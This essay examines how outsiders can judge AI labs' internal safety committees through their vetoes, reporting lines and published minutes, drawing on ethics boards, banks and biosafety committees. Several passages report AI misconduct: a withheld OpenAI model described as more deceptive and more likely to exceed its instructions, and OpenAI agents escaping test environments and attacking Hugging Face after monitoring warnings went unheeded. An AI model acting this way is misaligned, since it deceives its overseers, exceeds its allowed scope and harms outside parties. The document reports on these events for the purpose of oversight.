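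Microsoft at first denied that the tests had involved GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that small tests had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed those tests beforehand.

The safety board's veto failed on the first of the four questions because nobody brought the test to the board. The members' independence and how they would have voted therefore made no difference. Microsoft may have thought that a small trial didn't count as a release, which is one reason to check how a lab defines "release".

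OpenAI's directors seem to have known little more than the public. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey has written that the independent directors heard about the trial from an employee, after a long board meeting in which neither Altman nor the company's president had mentioned it. Some users in India complained online about Bing's strange behavior, but they couldn't tell that an approval was missing. The public found out about a year and a half later.

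### Axon's drones

Axon's ethics board could only advise, but for a time Axon followed its advice. In 2019 the board recommended against face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the technology for the time being. Axon had not yet launched the product, so giving it up was presumably less damaging than a public dispute.

In 2022 a majority of Axon's AI ethics board voted against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to put the drones in schools. Within days nine of the board's eleven members had resigned and the company had paused the project.

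The members had no power to stop the drones, but their public objections and resignations probably helped to do so. It is hard to know how much the resignations mattered, because many other people also criticised the plan.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jain said the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

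This decision was expensive for OpenAI. It came the day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI as a company will sometimes hold a model back.

It is much weaker evidence about any particular safety body, because neither account identifies who made the decision. Jain gave the reasons, but explaining a decision is not the same as making it. At least four sequences of events would fit what OpenAI disclosed:

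- The Safety Advisory Group recommended against release and Altman agreed.
- Altman or a person he designated decided without waiting for the group.
- The Safety and Security Committee used its power to halt the release, or let management know that it would.
- Jain's team withdrew the model before any of these bodies considered it.

The third would be the most important to know about, because it would be a use of the veto OpenAI promised two states. The company's written policies don't settle the matter, because the faults Jain described are closest to the loss of human control, and OpenAI may not need the advisory group's recommendation on that risk.

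Outsiders therefore can't tell which body decided. They could find out more about the board committee than about the advisory group, because a journalist can ask Kolter whether his committee voted, but nobody outside knows whom to ask about the group's recommendation.

It is unclear even whether the release was cancelled or delayed. Jackson describes it as scrapped, while CBS News wrote in its headline that OpenAI was "holding off". OpenAI said it would use the same underlying model for later versions while working on the faults, so the decision stopped GPT-6.1 Astra but may only have delayed the technology inside it.

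### What an unused veto suggests

Most labs' safety bodies have no publicly known blocks to their name. A simple calculation shows how much an outsider should read into that.

Suppose an effective safety body blocks 10% of the releases it reviews, while a captive one, which nearly always does what management wants, blocks 1%. The chance of twelve releases in a row without a block is 28% (0.9^12) if the body is effective and 89% (0.99^12) if it is captive. That record is therefore about three times as likely under a captive body, and a reader who began with even odds should now put the chance that the body is captive at 76%.

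A blocked release is stronger evidence than one that goes ahead. An effective body is ten times as likely as a captive one to block any given release, so one block favours "effective" by 10 to 1. If the other eleven releases went ahead, the full record of one block in twelve favours "effective" by about 3.5 to 1. It would take about 24 releases without a block to favour "captive" by 10 to 1, which is six years for a committee that reviews one model a quarter.

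These figures depend on assumptions that may well be wrong. The lab may keep its blocks secret. If the public hears of only one block in five, twelve releases without a known block favour "captive" by 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

A veto that is never used may still be working well, because staff may learn what the body won't accept and stop submitting it. An engineer who expects a refusal will fix the model first or drop the project. If staff withdrew nine in ten of the releases that an effective body would have blocked, its record would look almost the same as that of a body controlled by the people it is meant to check.

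Then there are the rates themselves, which nobody has measured for AI labs. The table shows how the conclusions change with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Twelve releases, no known block | One known block, taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| Effective bodies block 10%, captive ones 1% | 3.1 to 1 for captive | 10 to 1 for effective |
| Same rates, but the public hears of one block in five | 1.2 to 1 for captive | 10 to 1 for effective |
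| Same rates, but staff withdraw nine in ten releases that an effective body would block | About even | About even |
| Effective bodies block 3%, captive ones 1% | 1.3 to 1 for captive | 3 to 1 for effective |

Even a known block may not show that a safety committee can stop a release. Management may have wanted to cancel the release anyway, because the model was slow or a better one was nearly ready, and let the committee take the credit. A block is strong evidence of the committee's power only if the chief executive wanted the release and didn't get it. For GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders don't know whether anyone in OpenAI's leadership disagreed with the decision.

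An effective body may rarely refuse anything. American research ethics committees, known as IRBs, have about as strong a veto as a committee can have, yet outright refusals are rare, probably about 1% of studies or fewer, so most IRBs would look captive by the calculation above. There is no exact national figure because boards must register roughly how many studies they oversee but not how many they refuse.

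An effective safety body and a captive one look different once we count the changes they require as well as the releases they stop. An IRB that dislikes a study usually postpones it or sends it back for revision, and the researchers usually comply. Suppose that an effective safety body demanded changes to 40% of releases and a captive one to 5%. Twelve releases without a single change would then be about 250 times as likely with a captive body as with an effective one. A lab that wanted to show that its committee mattered could publish how many releases the committee had changed, and what the changes were, without naming anyone. It would need to describe the changes because a captive committee could easily ask for a new paragraph in the model report each time.

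A more direct test is to give the body something it ought to refuse. In 2009 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office sent three institutional review boards a plan to test a surgical gel that didn't exist. Two refused it, and the third, a company called Coast, approved it. Coast had turned down almost none of the several hundred proposals it had reviewed over the previous five years, but an ordinary board might have refused only a few of them, so Coast's record alone would hardly have revealed the problem. An auditor with access to a lab could run a similar test by giving the safety body a file on an invented model with a serious hidden fault, and could publish the result without identifying the members.

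## To whom the body reports

A safety body with a veto can still fail to stop a release if its findings arrive after the launch or go to someone who ignores them. Labs often describe the reporting line in a single phrase. The example committee "reports to the chief executive, with a copy to the board of directors", which leaves most of the arrangement unspecified.

### The parts of a reporting line

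"Reports to" can mean at least five things, and a lab can give each of them to a different person:

- who receives the body's findings, and when
- who sets its agenda, including which models it reviews
- who appoints and removes its members
- who sets their pay and the body's budget
- whether it can speak to the directors without management in the room

Internal auditors are employees who check their own company's controls. Like the members of a staff safety committee, they may have to criticise the people who employ them. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which sets the profession's standards, distinguishes two reporting lines for the chief auditor. The chief auditor reports *functionally* to the board, which approves the audit plan, the budget, and the chief auditor's appointment, removal and pay. The chief auditor usually reports *administratively* to the chief executive, who handles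 everyday matters such as expenses and staff policies. The standards also call for meetings between the chief auditor and the board without senior management.

A head of safety who presents to the directors once a year might truthfully claim to report to the board, even if the chief executive decides their bonus and can fire them. Reporting to the chief executive on administrative matters does much less harm if the directors control the bonus and any decision to dismiss.

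| Part of the line | Internal audit, under the profession's standards | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Example committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the findings | Board and senior management | Company leadership, which a board committee oversees | Chief executive, with a copy to the board |
| Sets the agenda | Board approves the plan | The company's framework; the group decides doubtful cases | Not given |
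| Appoints and removes | Board approves | Chief executive or designee | Not given |
| Sets pay and budget | Board approves | Not given | Not given |
| Meets directors without management | Yes | Not given | Not given |

A lab could fill every gap in the last two columns without naming anyone.

### Evidence from banks

A bank's chief risk officer monitors whether the bank is taking on more risk than it can bear. Some of these officers report to the chief executive and others to the board, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 tested both arrangements at the same time.

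Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, studied American banks, 372 of them in their broadest tests. They measured each bank's performance during the crisis by its share returns and return on equity. Both were significantly better, or at least less bad, at banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board. The usual measures of good governance, such as the independence of the directors, were mostly either unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

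Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the risk officer's standing at 74 large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They scored each company on measures such as whether the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Their main outcome was tail risk, measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

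Neither study proves that changing the risk officer's reporting line makes a bank safer. Cautious directors may both insist on hearing from the risk officer and turn down risky mortgages, in which case a reckless bank would gain little by copying their reporting structure. Comparing a bank with itself over time controls for its permanent habits but not for changes in attitude. For example, a new, more careful chief executive might raise the risk officer's pay and sell the worst assets in the same year. The bias could also run the other way, since a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire a strong risk officer.

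These outcomes are also a poor measure for AI labs. A bank's mistakes eventually show up in its share price and bad loans, but a lab that skips testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons may lose nothing for years.

The US Federal Reserve nevertheless requires the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company to report both to the board's risk committee and to the chief executive. At a lab, a safety body that reports directly to the board is a mildly good sign, perhaps mostly because it suggests that the directors wanted to hear bad news. A lab could also easily adopt Ellul and Yerramilli's pay measure by publishing its head of safety's pay as a share of its head of product's, without naming either.

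### Google's responsibility team

In August 2026, news outlets reported that Google would move a team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind, which builds its Gemini models, to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) credits the original story to Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, which had seen the internal email announcing the change. The move was part of a wider reorganisation due in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

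The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect their users psychologically. As far as the coverage shows, the team had no vote on releases, but any safety body that does depends on tests like these. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays the Journal's report, says the staff feared for the independence of their research. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right questions. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

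Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Daily News' unsigned summary, *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, lists the teams for model behaviour, privacy and security as staying at DeepMind, and adds that the transferred team would keep its access to DeepMind's computers.

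Two years earlier, Google had made the opposite move for the opposite reason. In *Building for our AI future*, a 2024 note to staff, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that responsible AI teams would move from Google Research to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Global affairs had also housed this kind of work before. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that the small team that checked projects against Google's AI principles was part of that department until a restructuring in early 2024.

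Distance from the developers can be an advantage. A bank would not want its risk officer to report to the head of trading, and a tester inside DeepMind presumably had managers with a launch date to meet. But the new managers' job includes defending Google to governments, so they too have an interest in which findings become known. The staff's worry about access seems stronger to me, because testers who don't know what a model's developers have changed may run the wrong tests.

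The transfer changed the administrative reporting line. Whether it also changed the functional line depends on two things Google's statement leaves unclear: who now sees the results first, and whether the team's head can take them to Alphabet's directors or to the forum that approves releases.

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive that August. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was not getting a new chief executive and was losing some of its independence to the rest of Google. A safety body required to report to the chief executive of DeepMind would have lost the person it reported to, even if nobody had changed that requirement.

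### How OpenAI's directors heard about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, who was on its board at the time, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that its members "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

"The board" here must mean the outside directors, since Sam Altman and two other OpenAI executives were also directors. Altman disputed Toner's account. He said that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, that the model behind it had been available for months, and that he had often discussed release plans with the board. Both accounts could be largely true, since directors may hear about a general plan without learning the release date. Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to matter as much as it did, so a duty to tell the directors about "major" launches might not have covered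 it.

A second episode is more troubling because it concerns a safety body's decisions. The reporter Keach Hagey has also written that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. If that is right, the directors had relied on the chief executive to report the safety board's decisions, and discovered the error only because one of them asked. Complaints of this kind contributed to Altman's brief removal in 2023. According to Tech Brew's summary of documents that the New Yorker obtained, the directors alleged that Altman had deceived them about safety protocols.

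### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The second failure came to light on 29 September 2026, in a New York Times report by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reprints the report's opening. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The New York Times had seen the emails. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) includes a longer extract. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

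The company had other warnings. After OpenAI's August technical report on the attack, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. Those signs came weeks before the attack, while the emails came months before it. According to the Times, nobody had reported on the emails until September.

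OpenAI's outside directors hadn't heard about ChatGPT, but these warnings did reach executives, who also had a release date to meet. The warnings seem to have gone no further, though the published extracts don't show whether anyone passed them to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times report. OpenAI's framework gives the decision on releases to the chief executive or a designee. Both descriptions may be accurate, since monitoring a test is a different decision from releasing a model. But a reader who knew only the framework would not learn of Brockman's and Stuckey's reported role.

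A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI takes every report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Some caution about hindsight is also fair, because staff at a large company send many worried emails and newspapers rarely report on the ones that came to nothing.

A warning is more likely to reach the directors if the safety body has a second route to them. For example, if a warning has to go through three managers and each passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the directors in about half of cases (0.8³ = 51%). Adding a separate route that works half the time raises the chance to 76%, provided the two routes don't fail for the same reason.

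California now requires something like that second route. Under SB 53, large developers must let employees who work on serious risks report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. An email sent straight to an executive may not count as such a report, and quarterly sharing could come too late if the release is next week.

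### Traces of a reporting line

An outsider without names can still follow a reporting line through the marks it leaves in public.

Announcements of new posts sometimes give the full reporting line. When Google put Marian Croak in charge of its responsible AI research in 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that Croak would answer to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI. Job advertisements do the same for less senior posts. Google DeepMind's *Head of Frontier Policy Partnerships*, an advertisement for a London post, shows that the lab was setting up its own policy function rather than leaving all such work to Google. If the lab in the example advertised for a secretary to its committee who "reports to the vice-president for product", readers would learn who controls the committee's paperwork. But an advertisement shows what the lab planned when it was hiring, and seldom covers who reads the findings.

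Reorganisations are harder to hide because they affect many people at once, some of whom talk to reporters. They can also be used to deal with critics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which a company breaks up the critics' team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. But reorganisations can have innocent reasons too, and outsiders can usefully compare the reasons a company gives each time, as with Google's two moves.

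The name on a safety report shows who takes responsibility for it, and may help readers find out what other roles that person holds. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan would be its Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so the same person had a large part in both building and judging the models. If a report carries only the company's name, readers can't use it to look for this kind of overlap.

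Court filings can show informal reporting routes as well as official ones, which few organisation charts do. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that he had written the outside directors a long memo criticising Altman and had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a complaint, which only makes allegations, but both tend to appear years after the events and cover only what the parties dispute.

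Whistleblowers are often the only people who can say whether an internal body made any difference. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told reporters that the company's safety procedures, including the safety board it shared with Microsoft, rarely seemed to slow anything down, according to the NZ Herald. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop Google's AI deal with the Pentagon by raising it with Jeff Dean over lunch and then writing to the chief executive. Such accounts are one-sided, and people who leave in anger are not a fair sample of the staff. Silence from former employees is even weaker evidence. Until May 2024, when Vox exposed the practice, OpenAI's exit papers threatened to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

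Outsiders can learn the most about whom a safety body reports to by combining sources. Two watchdog groups did this for *The OpenAI Files*, which Fortune (2025) describes as drawing on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. The same insider may appear in both a news story and a lawsuit, so outsiders risk counting one witness twice. Similarly, the many summaries of Google's transfer rely almost entirely on one source, the Wall Street Journal.

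### The committee that reports to its own judge

If the example committee blocks a model, the first person to read its reasons is the chief executive, who can override the block and may want the release more than anyone. The board's copy is therefore the important one, but the lab has not said when it goes out. If the directors meet every 13 weeks and receive the copy with their meeting papers, a model released on a random day will have been in use for six and a half weeks on average before they read the committee's objection.

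Most public evidence would not show when the board was sent its copy of the committee's findings. A job advertisement or a reorganisation, for example, might reveal only who runs the committee's office. A director could say, and outsiders would know whom to ask because the directors' names are public. A committee member who was willing to risk their job could also say. A journalist who gets to ask a director one question should ask whether the board received the committee's findings before or after the last release.

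The lab could fix the timing with one sentence: "The directors receive the committee's findings at the same time as the chief executive, and no override takes effect until they have met the committee's chair in private." The chief executive could still override the committee, but the directors would know about it in time to stop the release. A breach would also be easier to prove, because a named director could deny that the meeting took place.

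## What meeting records show

The example committee's minutes are internal, but the lab could publish much of their content without naming anyone. How much outsiders would learn depends on which parts it published.

### Seven records a lab could release

The table ranks seven records by how much they reveal. The last column describes the worst a weak committee could do and still produce the record truthfully.

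| Record | What a reader learns | What a weak committee could still do |
|---|---|---|
| That the body keeps minutes | Someone writes something down | Keep one line per meeting |
| Number of meetings | The body meets | Hold ten-minute calls |
| Attendance by type of member | Whether there was a quorum and whether external members came | Let the external members sit in silence |
| Decisions | Which models the body considered, and the outcome | Wave every model through |
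| Votes and dissents | Whether members disagreed openly | Settle every dispute before the vote |
| Reasons | What the members thought mattered | Have a lawyer write the reasons afterwards |
| Full minutes with redactions | What members asked, and whether they got answers | Hold the real discussion somewhere else |

Meeting records that list only attendance improve most when they add decisions, because readers can compare those decisions with the lab's public launches. If a lab launched five models in a quarter and its safety body decided on three, the lab launched two without the body's review. Readers can't make this comparison when a launch is secret, as with Microsoft's Bing trial in India.

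A lab that says only that it keeps minutes tells readers almost nothing, but the minutes may matter years later if a court or regulator demands them.

### Votes without names

Research ethics committees (IRBs) must record how many members voted each way but not who they were. That makes their rule a useful model for a lab. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB records* (2020) requires minutes with enough detail to show five things:

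- attendance at the meeting
- the actions the board took
- the vote on each action, with the number of members for, against and abstaining
- the basis for requiring changes to a study or refusing it
- a written summary of any disputed issues and how the board resolved them

In their 2017 guidance, *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings*, the US Food and Drug Administration and the federal Office for Human Research Protections recommend that minutes record attendance in enough detail to give each member's full name and capacity, such as scientist, nonscientist or unaffiliated. A lab could keep the names in its private minutes and publish only the capacities.

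The guidance includes a sample entry for a vote in which 15 members attend and one has a conflict of interest. The minutes therefore show 14 voting, with 12 for, 1 against and 1 abstaining. The board must not record the conflicted member as abstaining or count that person towards the quorum. This distinction would help readers of a lab's minutes, because an abstention may suggest doubt about the AI model, whereas a member with a conflict may simply have helped to build it.

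Some of the details would also prevent shortcuts at a lab. The quorum must hold for the whole meeting, so the agencies recommend recording when people arrive and leave. Members may not vote by email beforehand, which would stop a manager from collecting votes one at a time. A chair who suspends a study between meetings should report this to the board, and the minutes should summarise the discussion.

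Federal officials have cited boards for missing minutes, for inaccurate attendance lists, and for describing votes only as "passed unanimously". That phrase doesn't show how many people voted, so on the example committee, a unanimous vote of five would look the same as one of nine.

These rules require an institution to keep its IRB's minutes for at least three years after the research ends and to let federal officials inspect and copy them, but not to publish them. A lab that adopted the five requirements would have no inspector to check whether its minutes were accurate.

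### What ethics committees leave undiscussed

Minutes can satisfy the federal rule even if the members never discussed the main danger. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, observed and recorded 20 institutional review board (IRB) meetings at ten leading academic medical centres. The "common rule" is the set of federal regulations that lists what a board must consider. For each study under review, the researchers identified the relevant criteria that the application had not adequately addressed, then checked whether board members raised them.

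| Criterion | Reviews in which it needed discussion | Reviews in which members did not discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Weighing risks against benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Informed consent | 104 | 2 (2%) |

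Board members raised questions about consent or asked for changes to it in 88% of reviews. They were far less likely to ask whether a study's benefits justified its risks, though judging that is arguably the main reason to have a board. A lab's safety body could similarly spend its meeting on the wording of the model report and never ask whether the model is safe enough to release.

In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz called the boards' discussions thoughtful and serious and added, "They just sometimes don't cover everything." He suggested that staff could handle subjects such as privacy with a checklist, leaving the board more time for risk. Members may also have weighed the risks while reading the file and seen no need to speak. *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, an article on judging the quality of these boards, points out that a lack of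 discussion may only mean that a proposal is straightforward. That explanation is weaker here because Lidz and colleagues counted only criteria that the application had failed to address.

A lab could give its safety body a fixed list of questions and publish how many reviews covered each one. For example, it could report that the body discussed misuse in biology in three of four reviews without identifying any member.

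An attendance record can't show whether quiet members had a voice, so the same article suggests asking members regularly whether they feel heard. A lab could publish the result as a count, such as seven of nine members feeling able to object.

### The minutes of eleven Israeli companies

Researchers seldom get to read company minutes. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, analysed those of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Their earlier working paper of the same title (2011) describes the minutes in more detail. They cover one year per company, 402 board and committee meetings, and 2,459 separate issues. They run to 4,758 pages and record what each person said.

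The directors disagreed with the chief executive in only 2.5% of cases. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%, for example by rewriting the company's policy on which employees got a car. In 99% of cases they had only one option to consider. Still, in 63% of meetings they asked for information, took an initiative, or didn't vote in line with the chief executive.

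Votes revealed much less disagreement than the discussions did. Directors often argued before a vote, but many of those in the minority then voted with the majority. Two of the boards thought their chief executive's budget needed large cuts. One demanded a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the budget. A published list of votes would not have shown that disagreement.

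These rates are a rough guide to what to expect from a safety body. If the example committee takes twelve decisions a year and its members divide as often as the Israeli directors did at the average company (on 3.3% of votes), the chance of a whole year without a divided vote is 67% (0.967^12). A year of unanimous votes is therefore weak evidence that the members are docile.

A year with no requests for information, no initiatives and no votes out of line with management would be more worrying. The Israeli boards did at least one of these on 19.2% of issues, so the chance of twelve issues in a row with none is about 8%. The true chance is probably higher, because directors tended to concentrate on the same kinds of issue. A lab that publishes only votes therefore leaves out how often members asked for something, which is more informative.

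Some important decisions never came to a vote. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, its chief executive chose the new one and told the board about it as an update. Two meetings later, the directors approved the legal papers. At a lab, a record that "the committee received an update on the launch" could likewise describe a meeting where members were told of a decision already made.

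Directors made other decisions outside meetings. Four of the companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive during the year studied. At least two of the departures would have looked voluntary to the public, but directors had forced them. In one case, directors privately told the chief executive they wanted a change, and the company later announced he was leaving for a new job.

Government ministers appoint these companies' directors, who earned only $185 to $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors elsewhere to be more active. Few labs would keep minutes this detailed, so outsiders would probably see less of the debate among members at a lab than the researchers saw in Israel.

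### What the number of meetings means

If a lab reports that its safety body met eleven times last year, the body may have been responding to problems. Vafeas (1999), in *Board meeting frequency and firm performance*, studied 307 firms between 1990 and 1994 and found that those whose boards met more often were worth less, because boards met more after the share price had fallen. The extra meetings may have helped, since operating performance improved after years in which boards met unusually often.

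The pattern is not universal. In *The Impact of Corporate Board Meetings on Corporate Performance in South Africa*, Ntim and Osei (2011) found that, among 169 listed companies, those whose boards met more often tended to perform better. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* argues that the number of meetings is a good way to track one board's activity over time but is less reliable for comparing firms, partly because boards differ in size.

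Outsiders can therefore learn more from a change in one lab's meeting count than from comparing two labs' counts. If the example committee, which normally meets four times a year, met nine times, a journalist could reasonably ask what had gone wrong. But the committee might have met nine times because the lab had nine releases, so the meeting count is easier to interpret next to a count of releases.

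### How Delaware courts treat gaps in the minutes

Most people have no right to see a company's minutes, but section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect some of a company's records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Two lawsuits show what can happen when those records contain little about safety.

In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, killed three people who had eaten Blue Bell Creameries ice cream. A shareholder sued the company's directors. Managers had received tests that found listeria in some of the plants, but the board's minutes reflected "no board-level discussion" of them, as the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* recounts. A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand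 v. Barnhill* (2019).

Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the central passage of the ruling, in which the court explains that if a shareholder can plausibly claim that a board made no effort to stay informed about a problem critical to the business, a court can infer that the directors did not act in good faith. The judges did not decide whether the directors were liable, because at this early stage of a case a court assumes that the shareholder's allegations are true.

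Boeing's shareholders sued after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim against the directors go ahead. According to JD Supra, the judge concluded the shareholders had successfully alleged that most directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. The board later settled for $237.5 million.

The reasoning in both cases is that directors who discussed a deadly danger would normally have a record of it. If the minutes show no such discussion, a court may infer that none took place. The inference can be wrong, since a secretary may have left something out, but the directors then have to explain why the minutes don't mention it.

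Shareholders' right to inspect records is more useful if a lab's safety body is a board committee than if it is a staff committee. In 2025 Delaware narrowed section 220 mostly to formal records, including the minutes of the board and its committees and the material directors received for their decisions. Those records do not include the minutes of a staff committee. A shareholder might still see a document from the example committee if the directors received it before making a decision, which is another reason the board's copy matters. Companies can also require shareholders to keep what they read confidential, so the public may learn nothing until someone files a lawsuit.

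### Biosafety committees that publish their minutes

One group of American safety committees now has to publish its minutes routinely. Institutional biosafety committees review laboratory work with engineered genetic material, and there are thousands of them. In NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health told institutions to post the approved minutes of every meeting from 1 June 2025 onwards on a public website. They should do this immediately after the committee approves the minutes, once they have made any allowable redactions. Members of the public can still request older minutes. (NIH also publishes the members' names, which a lab would not have to copy.)

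The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) wrote in its minutes that it interprets the redaction rule as allowing it to remove a project's title only to protect trade or patent secrets, or for campus or national security. Research outside the NIH rules does not have to appear in the minutes.

Readers can check whether some published minutes are internally consistent. The June 2025 minutes from Nova Southeastern University (2025) include a table of the seven people present, showing whether each one has a vote, is a scientist and is affiliated with the university. Six have votes. The first decision passed by five votes to none, with a note that one member had not yet arrived. That accounts for all six votes, and readers could make the same check if the university deleted the names.

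Compliance looks reasonable at the institutions that post, though with gaps that a visitor to the website can't explain:

- Kansas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* lists a meeting for every month from June 2025 to March 2026.
- Florida Atlantic University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* lists six meetings between June and December 2025 and none in November. The committee may not have met that month, or the minutes may be missing.
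- Virginia Tech's *Meeting Minutes Archive* dates its entry for the meeting of 14 October to 2 December, which suggests a delay of seven weeks.

Outsiders can tell that minutes are missing only if the institution also publishes a schedule of meetings. There also seems to be no national count of how many institutions comply, and outsiders can't judge the thousands that may not post their minutes by a handful that do.

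Minutes posted "immediately after approval" can also appear months after the meeting. In August 2025 the committee at SDBRI (2025), a biomedical research institute in San Diego, approved the minutes of a meeting held the previous December. NIH did not require the institute to post those older minutes, but a committee with the same habits could publish its minutes eight months after a meeting and still comply. If the example committee approved its minutes at its next quarterly meeting, outsiders would read about a model roughly three months after the committee discussed it.

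### Objections to publishing

People write minutes differently when they know that outsiders will read them. At its August 2025 meeting, SDBRI's committee discussed the new policy and decided that its minutes would include a summary of each project, a risk assessment, the training involved and the biosafety level. After the Delaware rulings, lawyers also advised company directors on their records. Jones Day told directors to make sure that their "efforts and records" reflected the priority of safety. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stressed that oversight should be documented in a form that the company could hand over to shareholders.

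Better minutes may show only that a company has better lawyers, because it is easy to turn two minutes of talk into an impressive paragraph. Inventing a discussion is harder, since everyone who was in the room would know. Numbers are harder to embellish than prose, so it makes sense to ask a lab for vote counts and dates before asking for a narrative.

Publication may also drive frank discussion into private calls. The Israeli minutes show that directors settle important matters outside the boardroom even when they don't expect the public to read the record. Those directors also rarely divided, so publication can't be the main cause of unanimous votes. A lab can reduce the pressure on members by leaving out who said what. Under the federal guidance, IRB minutes need not be a transcript, and absent members may send their opinions in advance, as long as nobody counts them as votes. Members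 could still reach a deal privately, but they would have to vote at the meeting.

The most serious problem with publishing meeting records is that they could reveal dangerous details. If a lab explained that it had blocked a model because a particular safeguard failed, an attacker might learn where to look for the same flaw in models already on sale. Biosafety committees also discuss dangerous material, and they still publish redacted minutes. But much of the research they review ends up in journals, while a lab may never want to describe a weakness in its model. A lab would probably need to redact more of its reasons, or withhold them until it had fixed the fault. It would seldom have a security reason to hide how many members attended. If it labeled each redaction with the reason for it, readers could also see what share of the lab's reasons had been withheld for security.

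### A sample record for one quarter

The example committee could publish the following record without identifying any of its members. The models, dates and votes are invented.

| Published line | What it would let an outsider detect |
|---|---|
| The lab released four models. The committee considered three. Staff judged the fourth, an update, too small to review. | A release that skipped the review, because anyone can count the launches |
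| The committee met once, on 9 September. Members received the test results five days earlier. | A missed meeting, a review held after the launch, or too little time to read |
| Five employees and one external member attended. One employee left before the vote on Model C. | A meeting without a quorum or without external members |
| Model A: 0 votes to block, 6 against. | A long run of unanimous votes, once several quarters are available |
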